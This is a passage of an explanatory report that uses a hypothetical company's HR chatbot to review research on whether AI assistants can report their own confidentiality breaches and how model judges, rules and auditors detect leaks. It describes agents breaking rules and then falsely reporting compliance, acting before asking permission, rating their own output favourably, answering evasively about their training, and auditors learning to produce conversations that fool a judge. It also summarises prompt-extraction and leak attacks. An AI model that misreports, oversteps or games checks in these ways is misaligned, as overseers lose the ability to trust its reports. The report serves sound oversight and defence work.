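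Asking a model about a confidentiality rule may also make it more likely to keep the rule. GPT-4o leaked much less when it judged each piece of information before writing. If Larkfield's tester asks the adviser about the hardship fund and then sends the employee's question in the same conversation, the first question may prompt the adviser to keep a rule it would otherwise break. She needs to send the employee's question in a new conversation, because employees won't begin by reminding the adviser of its rule.

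She can still use the interview to find rules the adviser misstates, which may mean the prompt is badly worded. To check whether it follows a rule it states correctly, she has to send the message about the overdue rent several times in different words and read the replies.

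## Can an assistant report its own disclosures reliably?

The adviser broke its rule by telling an employee about the hardship fund, and Larkfield's tester found out only because she read the reply. Nobody in the personnel department has time to read every conversation, so she would like the adviser to flag such replies itself. This should be easier than predicting them, because the reply already exists and the adviser only has to compare it with the rule. How reliably the adviser flags them depends a good deal on how she asks.

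### Three ways to ask

She can ask the adviser to describe its configuration, including what it has been told to keep private. She can paste the rule and the employee's exchange into a new conversation and ask the model to grade the transcript. Or she can continue the employee's conversation and ask the adviser whether it has just disclosed anything confidential.

The adviser can describe its configuration from its system prompt and what it learned in training, but it cannot see the platform around it. Shen and colleagues found that OpenAI's server sent whole files to users' browsers in the background. An adviser on that platform could have truthfully denied revealing the insurers' comparison, because its own replies had not included any of it.

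An assistant's descriptions of itself tend to be generic when they come from training. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of what they would do in a described situation with their actual behaviour. The correlation was only 0.04, and better-worded questions raised it to at most 0.22. This weak correlation seemed to reflect how AI assistants behave in general, not how the particular model behaves. An adviser that says it always protects confidential information may likewise be repeating what assistants usually say.

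Grading a transcript requires hardly any self-knowledge, because the grader can read both the rule and the reply. A model with no prior access to the adviser's configuration could do it.

A report in the same conversation is harder to trust, partly because the model can see that it is judging its own text. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) had models write short stories about moral dilemmas from Reddit and then rate how harmful the stories were. Models rated their own earlier output more favourably than identical output attributed to another model, and did the same with computer code. Larkfield's tester would therefore do better to paste the exchange into a new conversation without saying who wrote the reply.

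### When the rule forbids a truthful answer

The confidentiality instruction is the other difficulty with asking in the same conversation. Suppose the employee asks the adviser whether it has just told him anything it shouldn't have. A truthful "yes, the hardship fund" would reveal that Larkfield has a rule about the fund, and a "no" would be false. The adviser could refuse to answer, but if it refused only after real disclosures, the refusal would reveal the same thing.

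Models handle this conflict differently. When Fairoze and colleagues asked outright for a secret number, some models acknowledged having confidential instructions, while others denied having a secret. A test that counts only disclosures passes both replies, even though the denial would mislead anyone who relied on it.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) includes a model's reasoning before a denial. The model, which had been specially trained, was asked whether its training had taught it to produce any special tokens. It reasoned that details of its training could be confidential, and drafted an answer saying that it added no extra tokens unless a task required them. It then checked whether the draft might "inadvertently confirm" anything, but not whether it was true. The conversation had no system prompt, so nobody had told the model there to keep anything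 confidential. This is one example from a model built for research, but it shows that a model can be secretive about itself without being asked to.

A self-assessment can also become a disclosure. In the audit by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, the attacking agent told Gemini 3.5 Flash that one part of its reply would be private, and asked it to consider there whether releasing the code was safe. The model correctly wrote that putting the code anywhere in its output would break its main instruction, but it included the code in that explanation and so disclosed it to the attacker.

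Larkfield could add a line to the system prompt allowing the adviser to answer auditors truthfully, but then any employee could claim to be an auditor. It is safer for the adviser to report somewhere employees can't see, such as in a separate grading conversation or through a tool that messages the personnel department. Larkfield already has the whole prompt, so an honest report reveals nothing new to it. This removes one reason for a false report, but models also give false reports when they have no secret to protect.

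### Tests in which a model checks its own leaks

Few researchers have directly tested whether a model that discloses something in an answer can then grade that answer correctly. One reason is that they usually see self-grading as a source of error and design their experiments to avoid it. For example, *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) had four models state their safety policies in 45 categories, then measured whether the models followed them. It used a fifth model to judge the difficult replies, expressly to avoid circular self-assessment.

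The closest test comes from research on defences. In *Sanitize Your Responses*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave four models prompts with worked examples that contained private information, as if Larkfield had pasted real employees' cases into its prompt to show the adviser how to answer. Attackers tried to get the models to repeat the private text, while ordinary users asked legitimate questions.

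Self-Defense, one of the defences tested, has a model check a finished reply for harmful content and revise any it finds. The table shows text overlap (ROUGE-L) on a scale from 0 to 100. A good check would reduce the leaked text without changing the useful answers.

| Model | Leaked text, no check | Leaked text, self-check | Useful answers, no check | Useful answers, self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
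| Llama 2 13B | 57.2 | 11.2 | 23.2 | 4.3 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 60.6 | 42.1 | 57.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5 | 10.6 | 33.1 | 15.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 45.8 | 8.5 | 60.2 | 3.7 |
| Average | 48.3 | 18.1 | 43.4 | 14.3 |

On average, the self-check removed 63 per cent of the leaked text and 67 per cent of the useful answers, so it evidently did little to distinguish leaks from proper answers. Qwen's result was the most lopsided, because its useful answers almost disappeared. Yet on a general conversation test, the check lowered Qwen's score only from 8.34 to 8.19 out of 10. The check may have been reacting to private material in the prompt, whether or not the reply disclosed any.

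Self-Evaluation, a different method, was more selective. On average, it cut leaked text from 48.3 to 27.2 and useful answers from 43.4 to 30.9. Both methods did better when one user asked the model to repeat what another had told it. In these tests, attackers recovered 28.8 per cent of the information without a defence, 8.6 per cent with Self-Defense and 2.5 per cent with Self-Evaluation. But these requests were blatant, and adding a safety instruction to the prompt was enough on its own to cut the figure from 28.8 to 12.8 per cent.

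These results suggest that models both miss leaks and raise false alarms, but they don't show how often. Fu and colleagues scored only the text that remained after the model had checked and revised it. If a leak survived, the model may have missed it, or noticed it and repaired it badly. If the revision spoiled an answer, the model may have raised a false alarm or edited clumsily. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and none had more than 32 billion parameters, so a current model may do much better.

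*LLM Self Defense* (2023), the source of the self-check, reports error rates for detecting harmful text, but not secrets. When the text came before the question, GPT-3.5 classified 99 per cent of cases correctly and Llama 2 classified 94.6 per cent. With the question first, Llama 2 flagged more than 40 per cent of harmless replies, including one about how to open a spreadsheet, so changing only the order can make a fairly good check nearly useless.

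Grading can be easy when the secret is distinctive and the grader can see the system prompt. In *Counterfactual Explainable Incremental Prompt Attack Analysis on Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 judged whether replies had revealed a protected prompt, especially its password, and a manual check of 1,000 cases found no mistakes. The paper doesn't separate GPT-4's verdicts on its own replies from its verdicts on other models' replies. If the secret is a password, a text search would work as well. One of the winning teams described in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) used an ordinary program to find and remove its secret, and used the model only to restore capital letters afterwards. When the team gave the model more complicated instructions, it often made unwanted edits.

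Fu and colleagues' own method uses a small classifier instead of asking the model to check itself. The classifier monitors the model's internal activity as it writes and interrupts the model when a leak seems to be under way. It was right about 97 per cent of the time, and the method reduced leaked text to 7.9 while useful answers stayed at 42.0. The models' internal activity therefore held information about leaks that the self-checks failed to use well. But Larkfield could not run such a classifier on a model that it reaches only through OpenAI's service.

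### Reports about other broken rules

There is more evidence on how models report on themselves under other kinds of rule, but none of it measures how an assistant like Larkfield's reports its own confidentiality breaches.

The most encouraging result comes from Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026). In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, they studied two Qwen3 models whose training leads them to say false things about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests. They chose 90 questions that often produced falsehoods and checked the replies against more than 1,500 facts. When asked to classify their own replies as true or false, the models did nearly as well as an uncensored model given the same task. A model can therefore say something false and still correctly identify it as false when asked. This favours asking a model to grade its replies over relying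 on what it volunteers.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied volunteered reports in *Unfinished-Bench*. They gave 12 open models office tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a rule, such as paying a grant that still needed a second signature. The user was away, and in the runs they examined most closely, the software kept prompting the agent to finish. When the rule was in an internal document, nearly all the violations came after the agent had displayed it; in 87 of 98 cases that a judging model examined, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it.

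The judging model then classified the agents' final reports after 178 violations. The middle column below includes reports that described the action without calling it a violation, as well as two that didn't mention the action.

| Model | Violations judged | Falsely reported compliance | Did not acknowledge a violation | Disclosed the violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 20 | 12 | 7 | 1 |
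| Muse Glimmer 30B | 19 | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash-Next | 20 | 7 | 0 | 13 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 10 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| GLM 5.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agents disclosed 67 of the 178 violations (38 per cent), often with a justification, and falsely reported compliance after 60. In one case gpt-oss-120b published a status update to thousands of subscribers without the required approval, then listed it as a draft still waiting for that approval. Three models made no false reports, but they had few cases, and even ten reports with no false ones are compatible with a true rate of up to 26 per cent. Nobody asked the agents whether they had broken a rule, and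 a direct question might have produced more admissions.

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, tested whether agents misreport because they have lost track of what happened. They built pairs of tasks that differed in one fact, which decided whether the agent was allowed to take a particular action, and compared the agent's report with the software's log. When agents had seen that fact before taking a forbidden action, 5 per cent of reports were false for Gemma 4, 7 per cent for gpt-oss-20b, 46 per cent for Qwen 3.8 and 71 per cent for Muse Glimmer.

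In many of the cases that led to false reports, the agent took the forbidden action, then asked permission as though it had not yet acted. When permission was denied, it reported that it had been unable to go ahead. Across 1,081 violations, 70 per cent of reports were false when the agent had asked permission after acting, and 8 per cent were false when it hadn't. Showing the agent the true log before it wrote its report lowered the rate of false reports in these cases only from 80 to 71 per cent, so forgetting can't explain most of them. An adviser that reports in the same conversation can also see its earlier reply, but its report may still be false.

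Lee and colleagues also tested all four of these models, but the two studies rank them differently. Muse Glimmer did badly in both. Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance in 12 of 20 cases for Lee and colleagues, while Fayyazi and colleagues found only 5 per cent of its reports false. For Qwen 3.8 27B, Lee and colleagues found no false reports in ten cases, while Fayyazi and colleagues found 46 per cent false. The studies define a false report differently and put the agents under different pressures. Larkfield can't assume that either study's figure for its model will hold for the adviser.

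### A reporting channel that models seldom use

Larkfield might give the adviser a tool for reporting its own mistakes. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, gave four models tools that sent such reports to a human or an AI monitor. The misbehaviour to be reported was following a planted hint to the answer of a maths or science problem, treating such a hint as a leaked answer, or tailoring advice to a user's age or another personal attribute. GPT-5 read each session and decided whether there was something to report.

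When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16 per cent of the cases that warranted it. Requiring them to use the tools at least once raised this to about 87 per cent, and rewarding them for using the tools raised it to 147 per cent, so they filed more reports than there were cases to report. Under the requirement, gpt-oss-120b filed reports at a rate of about 72 per cent, although only 57 per cent of sessions contained misbehaviour. If each report concerned a different session, at least a fifth of its reports were unwarranted.

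The models also had to rate the severity of each case. GPT-5 rated 478 of the reported cases as medium or high, but the models rated 474 of those as low. The models did report high-severity misbehaviour but mislabelled it, so the paper's summary is misleading when it says that they never report it. They were much better at naming the kind of misbehaviour. Two models were right about reward hacking in 95 to 99 per cent of their reports.

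The models and GPT-5 rated the behaviour using the same definitions, which were based on how far it had affected the output, not how much harm it did. A belief that tailoring advice to a user's age is often sensible should therefore not have made their ratings differ. The models also preferred whichever monitor sounded least strict. When Golchin and Wetter offered junior, senior and lead human reviewers, the lead reviewer received almost no reports. If Larkfield's adviser behaved like this, its reports might help Larkfield find conversations to read, but Larkfield should not use them to decide which ones can wait.

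### Can models observe their own states?

Some of these failures might occur because models have little access to their own workings. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, ICLR 2026) tested this without asking models to describe themselves, because they can produce convincing self-descriptions from text they have read.

In one game, a model could answer a difficult question or pass it to a simulated teammate. A model with a usable sense of its own confidence would pass the questions it was likely to get wrong. Models did this to some extent, but after controlling for how difficult the questions looked, the correlation between internal uncertainty and passing was at most about 0.5. In the other game, Ackerman told a model that its previous answer was wrong, without showing it the answer, and asked for a different one. The model had to work out what it would have said. Only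 GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did this on both sets of questions in a way that simpler strategies couldn't explain. Newer models tended to judge their confidence better, so models released since these tests may have improved.

This limitation affects some reports more than others. The adviser can detect that it has named the hardship fund just by reading its reply. But Fairoze and colleagues recovered secret numbers from lists that left them out, so the text contained no visible disclosure. The model would have had to detect that the secret had influenced its choice of numbers, and Ackerman's results give little reason to expect that. Asking the adviser about its disclosures will therefore probably miss those that a reader can't see.

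Training can improve self-reports. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (July 2026) describe a method for finding out what further training has taught a model. They took versions of a Qwen model that had learned behaviours such as switching to French after a secret trigger word. For each version, they represented the learned behaviour as the difference between the model's internal activity on its training examples and its activity on ordinary text. They then trained a small add-on that kept this pattern active while the model answered general questions about itself.

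They asked each model 100 such questions, five times each, and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers described the right behaviour. The average success rate was 66 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for an earlier method that trains a single add-on to use on many models. The share of answers that confidently described a behaviour the model didn't have fell from 59 to 29 per cent. Human checks suggested that this share fell by less, by a factor of between 1.3 and 1.7.

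The reports seem to reflect what the model has learned, not just what its training examples contained. In the French case, the success rate stayed at or below 8 per cent until the model had largely acquired the behaviour, then rose above 50 per cent. But the method needs the model's weights and the data used to train it further. Larkfield has neither, and its rules are in a prompt. It would also have trouble using a method in which nearly three in ten answers are made up but stated confidently.

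Providers are better placed to train models to report on themselves. Golchin and Wetter report that Bruce Lee, Chen Yueh-Han and Tomek Korbak trained agents to report their own scheming through a tool, which reduced undetected scheming more than comparable outside monitors did. Kutsyk and Zieliński describe Split Personality Training, which gives a model a second "honest persona" that reviews each reply and passes or fails it. The method detected 96 per cent of cases in a test with a specially prepared Llama model. Training can therefore raise the low rates at which language models volunteer reports, though neither result concerns confidentiality.

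### What an admission or a denial is worth

Larkfield could still argue that self-assessment is worth having as a first screen. It takes one extra request per conversation, and even an unreliable report might help the staff decide where to look.

Suppose the adviser has had 1,000 conversations and disclosed something in 100 of them. It admits to 38 of these, the same share of violations that Lee and colleagues' agents admitted. We also assume that it wrongly confesses in 2 per cent of the other 900 conversations, which is 18.

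The staff then have 56 admissions to read, and 38 of them (68 per cent) lead to a real disclosure, compared with about six expected from reading 56 conversations at random. The other 944 conversations ended in a denial, but 62 of them contain a disclosure, so a denial lowers the chance of a disclosure only from 10 per cent to 6.6 per cent. The screen is an efficient way to find disclosures, but it would be a mistake to clear a conversation because the adviser denied one.

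An admission is worth this much only if the adviser rarely confesses to things it hasn't done. If it wrongly confessed in 20 per cent of clean conversations, only 17 per cent of its 218 admissions would be genuine. Golchin and Wetter's results suggest that rewarding reports could make false confessions more common. Accusing questions might do the same, since Agarwal and colleagues found that models readily gave way when a user reproached them for something they hadn't done wrong.

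Larkfield can guard against this by wording the question neutrally and requiring the adviser to quote the passage it thinks it should have withheld. A program can immediately check that the passage appears in the conversation, and a member of staff can compare it with the system prompt, so nobody has to rely on the adviser's word. An admission without a quotation is much weaker evidence, because the model may have invented both the rule and the breach.

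To make a denial informative, Larkfield would have to measure how often the adviser misses a disclosure. It could collect 100 transcripts with known disclosures, some reworded, and 100 without any, and have the model grade each one in a new conversation with the rule in view. If the model caught 95 of the 100 disclosures and wrongly flagged 2 of the 100 other transcripts, a denial in the earlier example would lower the chance of a disclosure from 10 per cent to 0.6 per cent.

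That figure would hold only for disclosures like those in the test set. Wang, Yu and colleagues read the reasoning behind leaks and found models deciding that all the information was relevant, then going straight on to draft the email. A model that didn't recognise a detail as private when it wrote the reply may miss it again when it grades the reply. Showing it the rule should help with the hardship fund, which the rule names, but will help less with a colleague's illness that no rule mentions. If the adviser denies disclosing the illness, it may be repeating the misjudgement that caused the disclosure.

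## How well do outside judges detect disclosures?

The adviser may repeat its own misjudgements when it grades itself, so Larkfield could use an outside judge instead. The judge could be a person, a separate model, or a program that applies a fixed rule, and these can reach different verdicts on the same reply.

### One reply, three verdicts

An employee writes that he is behind with his rent and asks whether there is any help he hasn't heard about. The adviser replies: "I can help you apply for a salary advance or put you in touch with the debt-advice line. There is one more source of help, but I can only discuss it with people who already know its name."

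A program that searches the reply for "hardship fund" finds nothing. Measuring word overlap hardly helps, because the reply has only three of the 14 words in Larkfield's rule in the right order. A model judge that can read the rule would probably recognise a partial paraphrase, since the reply reveals that something exists and on what condition the adviser will discuss it. A member of the personnel department might also remember that last month's staff newsletter mentioned the hardship fund, and realise that anyone who read the newsletter can work out the rest.

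A yes-or-no verdict can't express these differences. *SEPS* (2025), a paper on making models forget things they learned in training, uses a model judge to sort answers into five levels. The examples in this table are invented.

| Level | What the reply gives away | Example from the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No information | "I can tell you about salary advances." |
| 2 | Very little | "There are some things I can't discuss." |
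| 3 | Some relevant information | "There is one more source of help, but I can only discuss it with people who already know its name." |
| 4 | Most of it, with minor omissions or errors | "I'm not supposed to mention the hardship fund." |
| 5 | All of it | "I may mention the hardship fund only if you ask for it by name." |

The program would put the reply at level 1, the model judge at level 3 and the member of staff at perhaps level 4. Larkfield still has to decide which level counts as a disclosure. Level 3 already breaches the hardship-fund rule, but it may be acceptable for the insurers' comparison, because the adviser is supposed to answer questions from that document.

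### What a rule can measure

Rules take little compute and give the same verdict every time, but a score based on matching words can be misleading even when calculated correctly. In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) studied a way of saving memory by discarding part of what a model has stored about its input. They gave models a system prompt with a confidentiality instruction, asked for the prompt, and measured how much of its text came back. As they discarded more, the models increasingly ignored the instruction and the leakage score rose. At very high levels of compression the score fell again, because the models had also lost the text they were supposed to protect. A low score could therefore mean either that a model was withholding the prompt or that it could no longer reproduce it.

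A rule can also filter messages before a model judges them. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (2026) tested tutors that should help students without giving them the answer. A program flagged messages that contained the digits of the final answer, and a model judge then decided whether each was a real leak. This saves work and removes false alarms, but the program would miss an answer written as "a dozen" instead of 12, and the judge would never receive that message.

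### How often model judges agree with people

Several studies from 2026 compared model judges with human labels. Guo and colleagues checked the judge that scored their agents' leaks. *MuPPET* (2026) covers assistants in conversations with several people, and *PersistBench* (2026) covers assistants that bring up stored memories where they don't belong. The last column gives Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

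| Study | Cases checked | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, whole tasks | 50 | 92.0% | 0.83 |
| Guo and colleagues, single protected items | 157 | 95.5% | 0.89 |
| *MuPPET*, three models | 103 | 94.2–96.2% | 0.87–0.92 |
| *PersistBench*, five-point scale | 52 | 53.8% | 0.63 (weighted) |

Guo and colleagues attribute their high agreement largely to clear written statements of what was private, and to the requirement that the judge point to the leaked content. The *PersistBench* judge had a harder task because it had to grade something partly subjective on a five-point scale. Its grade was within one point of the human grade in 46 of the 52 cases. It flagged 85 per cent of the cases that the annotator considered a problem, but the annotator agreed with only 68 per cent of its flags. A single annotator gave all the human grades, so some of the disagreement may be due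 to that person.

Examples also help judges. *PrivacyAlign* reports that judges agreed more with one another and with the researchers' labels after seeing how people had annotated other responses to the same task. Larkfield could give its judge a few graded replies along with the rule.

### An automated audit of the GPT store

A model judge can evaluate hundreds of assistants. Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, used one to check whether GPTs broke OpenAI's usage policies. A disclosure audit could follow the same steps, though their study didn't test whether GPTs kept secrets.

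The researchers' software searched the GPT store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework", which relate to OpenAI's rules on romantic companionship, other people's privacy and academic dishonesty. It found 821 GPTs in under 25 minutes, and the researchers finished testing 782 of them. GPT-4o read each GPT's title and description and wrote requests to suit it. The software then sent each GPT five plain requests through the ordinary web page, pausing whenever it reached OpenAI's message limit.

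GPT-4o also judged the replies. OpenAI's policies are short and abstract, so the researchers expanded each one into a list of forbidden behaviours, such as completing an assignment for a student. The judge compared every reply with that list and gave a verdict and a brief reason. One violation was enough to mark a GPT as non-compliant.

By this standard, 459 of the 782 GPTs (58.7 per cent) broke a policy. The rate was 98.0 per cent for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4 per cent for cybersecurity ones. When the researchers sent the same requests to GPT-4 and GPT-4o without customisation, about 93 per cent of the verdicts stayed the same. Most violations therefore seem to come from the underlying model.

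To check the judge, three of the researchers first labelled 30 exchanges independently. They agreed well on plain requests (0.826 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but hardly at all on requests disguised as fiction or role-play (0.126). They dropped the disguised requests, partly because they had no reliable human verdicts to compare with the judge's. One researcher then labelled 40 plain exchanges without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge matched 39 of the 40 labels (97.5 per cent), which is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 87 per cent.

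Failing a GPT for one bad reply also magnifies the effect of the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flags 2.5 per cent of acceptable replies, a GPT that gives five acceptable replies has a 12 per cent chance of failing (1 − 0.975^5 = 0.119). For cybersecurity GPTs, the error rate must have been below 2.5 per cent, since only 7.4 per cent of them failed, but false alarms could still account for many of those failures.

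The whole audit cost $10.06 in model calls. Rodriguez and colleagues put five minutes of human review at about $1.25 per GPT, which would have come to nearly $1,000 for all of them.

### Following a long conversation

Das and colleagues tested whether a judge can spot a disclosure of private information as a conversation develops. An agent handles an insurance claim for a patient or schedules an interview for a job candidate. An adversary model plans how to obtain one protected item and revises its plan after each reply, for up to 100 turns. After every turn, a separate auditor model with access to the protected item rates how clearly the conversation has revealed it, on a scale from 1 to 10. A score of 9 or more counts as a leak.

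Human annotators judged 20 conversations in each of six set-ups, and the auditor was scored against their verdicts. It caught 66 of the 68 leaks and raised no false alarms. In the two cases it missed, the agent had openly stated the patient's family history, but the auditor required more evidence, for instance because the conversation had also mentioned hypothetical conditions. The paper calls an alarm a "certain indication" of a leak in these experiments. However, only 52 of the conversations were free of leaks, so the result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 5.6 per cent.

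The researchers also looked for leaks by implication. One agent mentioned that a patient took sertraline, an antidepressant, and the adversary correctly inferred depression. To detect such leaks, the researchers had the adversary guess the secret 20 times from altered versions of the conversation. The auditor recorded a leak if at least 90 per cent of the guesses agreed and were correct. It recorded leaks for 70 per cent of patients with one type of adversary and 60 per cent with another.

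A correct guess doesn't prove that the agent leaked anything, though Das and colleagues regard this check as error-free because the program only compares a guess with the truth. Adversaries sometimes guessed a common condition such as depression after a purely general discussion, and they guessed wrong about all the patients who had no mental health condition. If a patient did have depression, the same guess would have counted as a leak. A fairer test is how much the conversation raises the probability that the adversary assigns to the right answer, which the researchers measured separately.

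### A judge that raised too many alarms

In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a model to look for rules broken by a simulated flight-booking agent. The agent had eight tools and 20 rules, including bans on revealing internal fare codes and system prompts. The auditor, a small Qwen model, could see only what a customer would see. After it sent a message, software examined the full record of the conversation, including hidden tool calls, and rewarded the auditor for any violations. The auditor earned the full reward the first time the agent broke a particular rule in a conversation, half the second time and nothing after that, which encouraged it to look for new faults.

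In 50 test conversations, the best trained auditors found violations of 12 of the 20 rules. A much larger model without this training found violations of 7. The agent rarely made or changed a booking, so several of the remaining rules seldom applied.

Programs could check 16 of the rules. The other four, including the ban on revealing fare codes, seemed to require understanding meaning, so the researchers used a model judge for these during training. Two of the researchers later labelled 208 cases and disagreed on one. The table compares the judge's verdicts with theirs on the other 207.

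| | People found a violation | People found none |
|---|---|---|
| Judge found a violation | 38 | 121 |
| Judge found none | 4 | 44 |

The judge caught 38 of the 42 real violations but also flagged 121 of the 165 cases in which there was none. Only 24 per cent of its alarms were right, and for fare codes only 18 per cent. It agreed with people in 39.6 per cent of cases. Given how often each side reported violations, chance alone would have produced 34.1 per cent agreement, which gives this kappa:

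(0.396 − 0.341) / (1 − 0.341) = 0.08

The judge was consistently wrong, but an earlier check had missed this because it measured only whether the judge gave the same label when the researchers repeated a question. The judge did so more than 90 per cent of the time, which made it look dependable.

Training the auditor led the judge to report more false violations. One rule required the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing a booking. With one of the three training methods, the judge's count of violations of this rule rose from 133 to 302 during training, but a program that checked the agent's actions confirmed none of them. The auditor had learned to produce conversations that the judge misread. Mishra and colleagues then rescored everything with programs, and the best result fell from 12 rules to 11. They acknowledge that the programs may miss violations that depend on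 meaning.

### Why most alarms may be false

About a fifth of the cases that Mishra and colleagues labelled were real violations. Disclosures should be much rarer in Larkfield's ordinary traffic, so even a good judge would raise mostly false alarms there.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the adviser's responses disclose something. The judge has 95 per cent sensitivity, meaning that it catches 95 per cent of disclosures, and 95 per cent specificity, meaning that it clears 95 per cent of harmless responses. Out of 10,000 responses, 100 contain a disclosure and the judge catches 95 of them. It also flags 5 per cent of the other 9,900, which is 495. The share of its alarms that are right is:

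95 / (95 + 495) = 0.161

Staff who read all 590 flagged responses would find a real disclosure in about 16 per cent of them. But they could largely trust the judge when it cleared a response, since only five of the 9,410 cleared responses would contain a disclosure.

The same judge's alarms would be much more reliable in an attack test. If half the responses contained a disclosure, 95 per cent of its alarms would be right. More than half of Das and colleagues' conversations contained a disclosure, so the lack of false alarms in their test is a poor guide to ordinary use.

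Larkfield would gain more from better specificity than from better sensitivity. If a judge caught every disclosure but still had 95 per cent specificity, 17 per cent of its alarms would be correct. With 95 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity, 49 per cent would be correct.

Larkfield could also send the 590 flagged responses to a second judge with the same error rates. If the two judges' errors were independent, the second would confirm about 90 real disclosures and 25 false alarms, so 78 per cent of the confirmed responses would be real disclosures. If it made exactly the same mistakes as the first, the figure would stay at 16 per cent.

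### When the judge and the assistant share a model

A judge that runs on the same model as the assistant it checks is likely to make many of the same mistakes. Das and colleagues used a single Qwen model by default for the agent, the adversary and the auditor. Rodriguez and colleagues tested GPTs built on OpenAI's models, and used GPT-4o both to write the requests and to judge the replies. If the same model also writes the test requests, those requests may never cover information that it doesn't classify as private, such as a colleague's illness.

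Das and colleagues' auditor ran on the same model as the agent in most of these tests but missed only two leaks, probably because it had access to the secret and only needed to check whether the agent revealed it. A shared blind spot should matter more when the judge receives a general instruction, such as to look for anything confidential, and must decide for itself what is private.

A judge from another developer is less likely to repeat the assistant's errors, since Tan and colleagues found that models usually don't share each other's consistent errors. But different judges can disagree on borderline cases. When Das and colleagues compared auditors built on Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models, agreement on the exact score was as low as 68 per cent. Allowing a difference of up to three points raised agreement to as much as 87.8 per cent, but even a one-point difference can change the verdict,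 because a response must score at least 9 to count as a leak.

### Showing the secret to the judge

A judge is more accurate when it has the secret, but someone has to share it. If Larkfield hired an outside company to check replies against the insurers' comparison, Larkfield might break its licence just by sending the comparison. The company would also see what employees had written about their debts and health.

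In *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*, Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this audit-induced privacy exposure. Their system, SealCall, checks an agent's proposed actions, such as sending an email, before the agent carries them out. It uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

The customer's own software converts the user's task, the proposed action and the relevant history into a list of numbers and encrypts it. The auditing company compares this list with encrypted examples of unsafe actions and returns encrypted similarity scores. The customer's software decrypts the scores and blocks the action if the highest one reaches a threshold:

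unsafe if max(z · p₁, z · p₂, …, z · pₖ) ≥ τ

Here z is the proposed action, each p is an unsafe example, and τ is the threshold. The company never sees the email or the scores.

Encryption did not change any of the 760 SealCall decisions compared with unencrypted versions, and scoring an action took 0.176 seconds in a typical configuration. SealCall's judgements were less impressive, with an F1 score of 0.840 on 1,252 actions (F1 combines the share of unsafe actions caught with the share of alarms that are right, and 1 is perfect). It wrongly flagged about one safe action in nine.

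SealCall also handled permissions poorly. The researchers wrote 80 groups of four cases in which the proposed action stayed the same but the permitted recipient, the purpose or another condition changed. SealCall didn't get all four cases right in any group. That would be a serious weakness in a judge of disclosures, because the same reply can be proper for one person and a breach for another. The design also depends on the auditing company doing the calculation honestly, since a dishonest one could return false scores.

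Larkfield could avoid most of the exposure by using a judge from OpenAI, which already holds the system prompt, files and conversations. But that judge would be more likely to share the adviser's blind spots. A model from another developer, run on Larkfield's own computers, would avoid both problems if Larkfield could maintain it.

### Permission, reporting and extracted files

Researchers can avoid most questions of consent by testing assistants they set up themselves. Das and colleagues used synthetic patient data, and Mishra and colleagues used a simulated airline. Mishra and colleagues warn that a trained auditor could also help attackers find faults, and they present their own auditor as a tool for the companies that run agents.

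Rodriguez and colleagues surveyed other people's GPTs in the public store through the ordinary web page, and kept within OpenAI's message limits to avoid disrupting the service. They emailed OpenAI a report on the violations, with examples. Five days later OpenAI expressed interest but asked them to submit a public form for each GPT, which was impractical for hundreds. Two weeks after that exchange, seven of the reported GPTs were no longer in the store.

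Reporting these violations to the platform made sense, because the builders were breaking its rules and could have refused if the researchers had asked permission. But when an assistant leaks, the builder is the victim and needs to know too. Shen and colleagues reported the file leaks they found to OpenAI, but only a builder can decide whether to withdraw a document or warn the people it describes.

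Researchers handle extracted material differently. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues hid the planted code even from their own attacking agent. Wu and colleagues tested defences on copies rather than on the original GPTs, but the copies reused instructions that other people had written. Shen and colleagues read hundreds of downloaded files to check them for copyright infringement.

That study needed the contents, but a tester can show that a file is exposed without keeping them. She could record the file's title and size, compute a digital fingerprint of it, and delete her copy. The builder could later match the fingerprint to the original.

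## Which protections reduce disclosure?

Larkfield decides what goes into the adviser's configuration and how to word the instructions. Most other protections depend on OpenAI, which trains the model, can check replies before they reach the employee, and controls access to the files.

### Leaving things out

Jiang, Jin and He (2024), in *PromptKeeper*, point out that the only way to keep a system prompt perfectly private is not to give it to the model. Larkfield would then have no adviser, but it can still leave out of the prompt whatever the adviser doesn't need. Anthropic also advises builders to leave out unnecessary content, adding that such content distracts the model from instructions about leaks.

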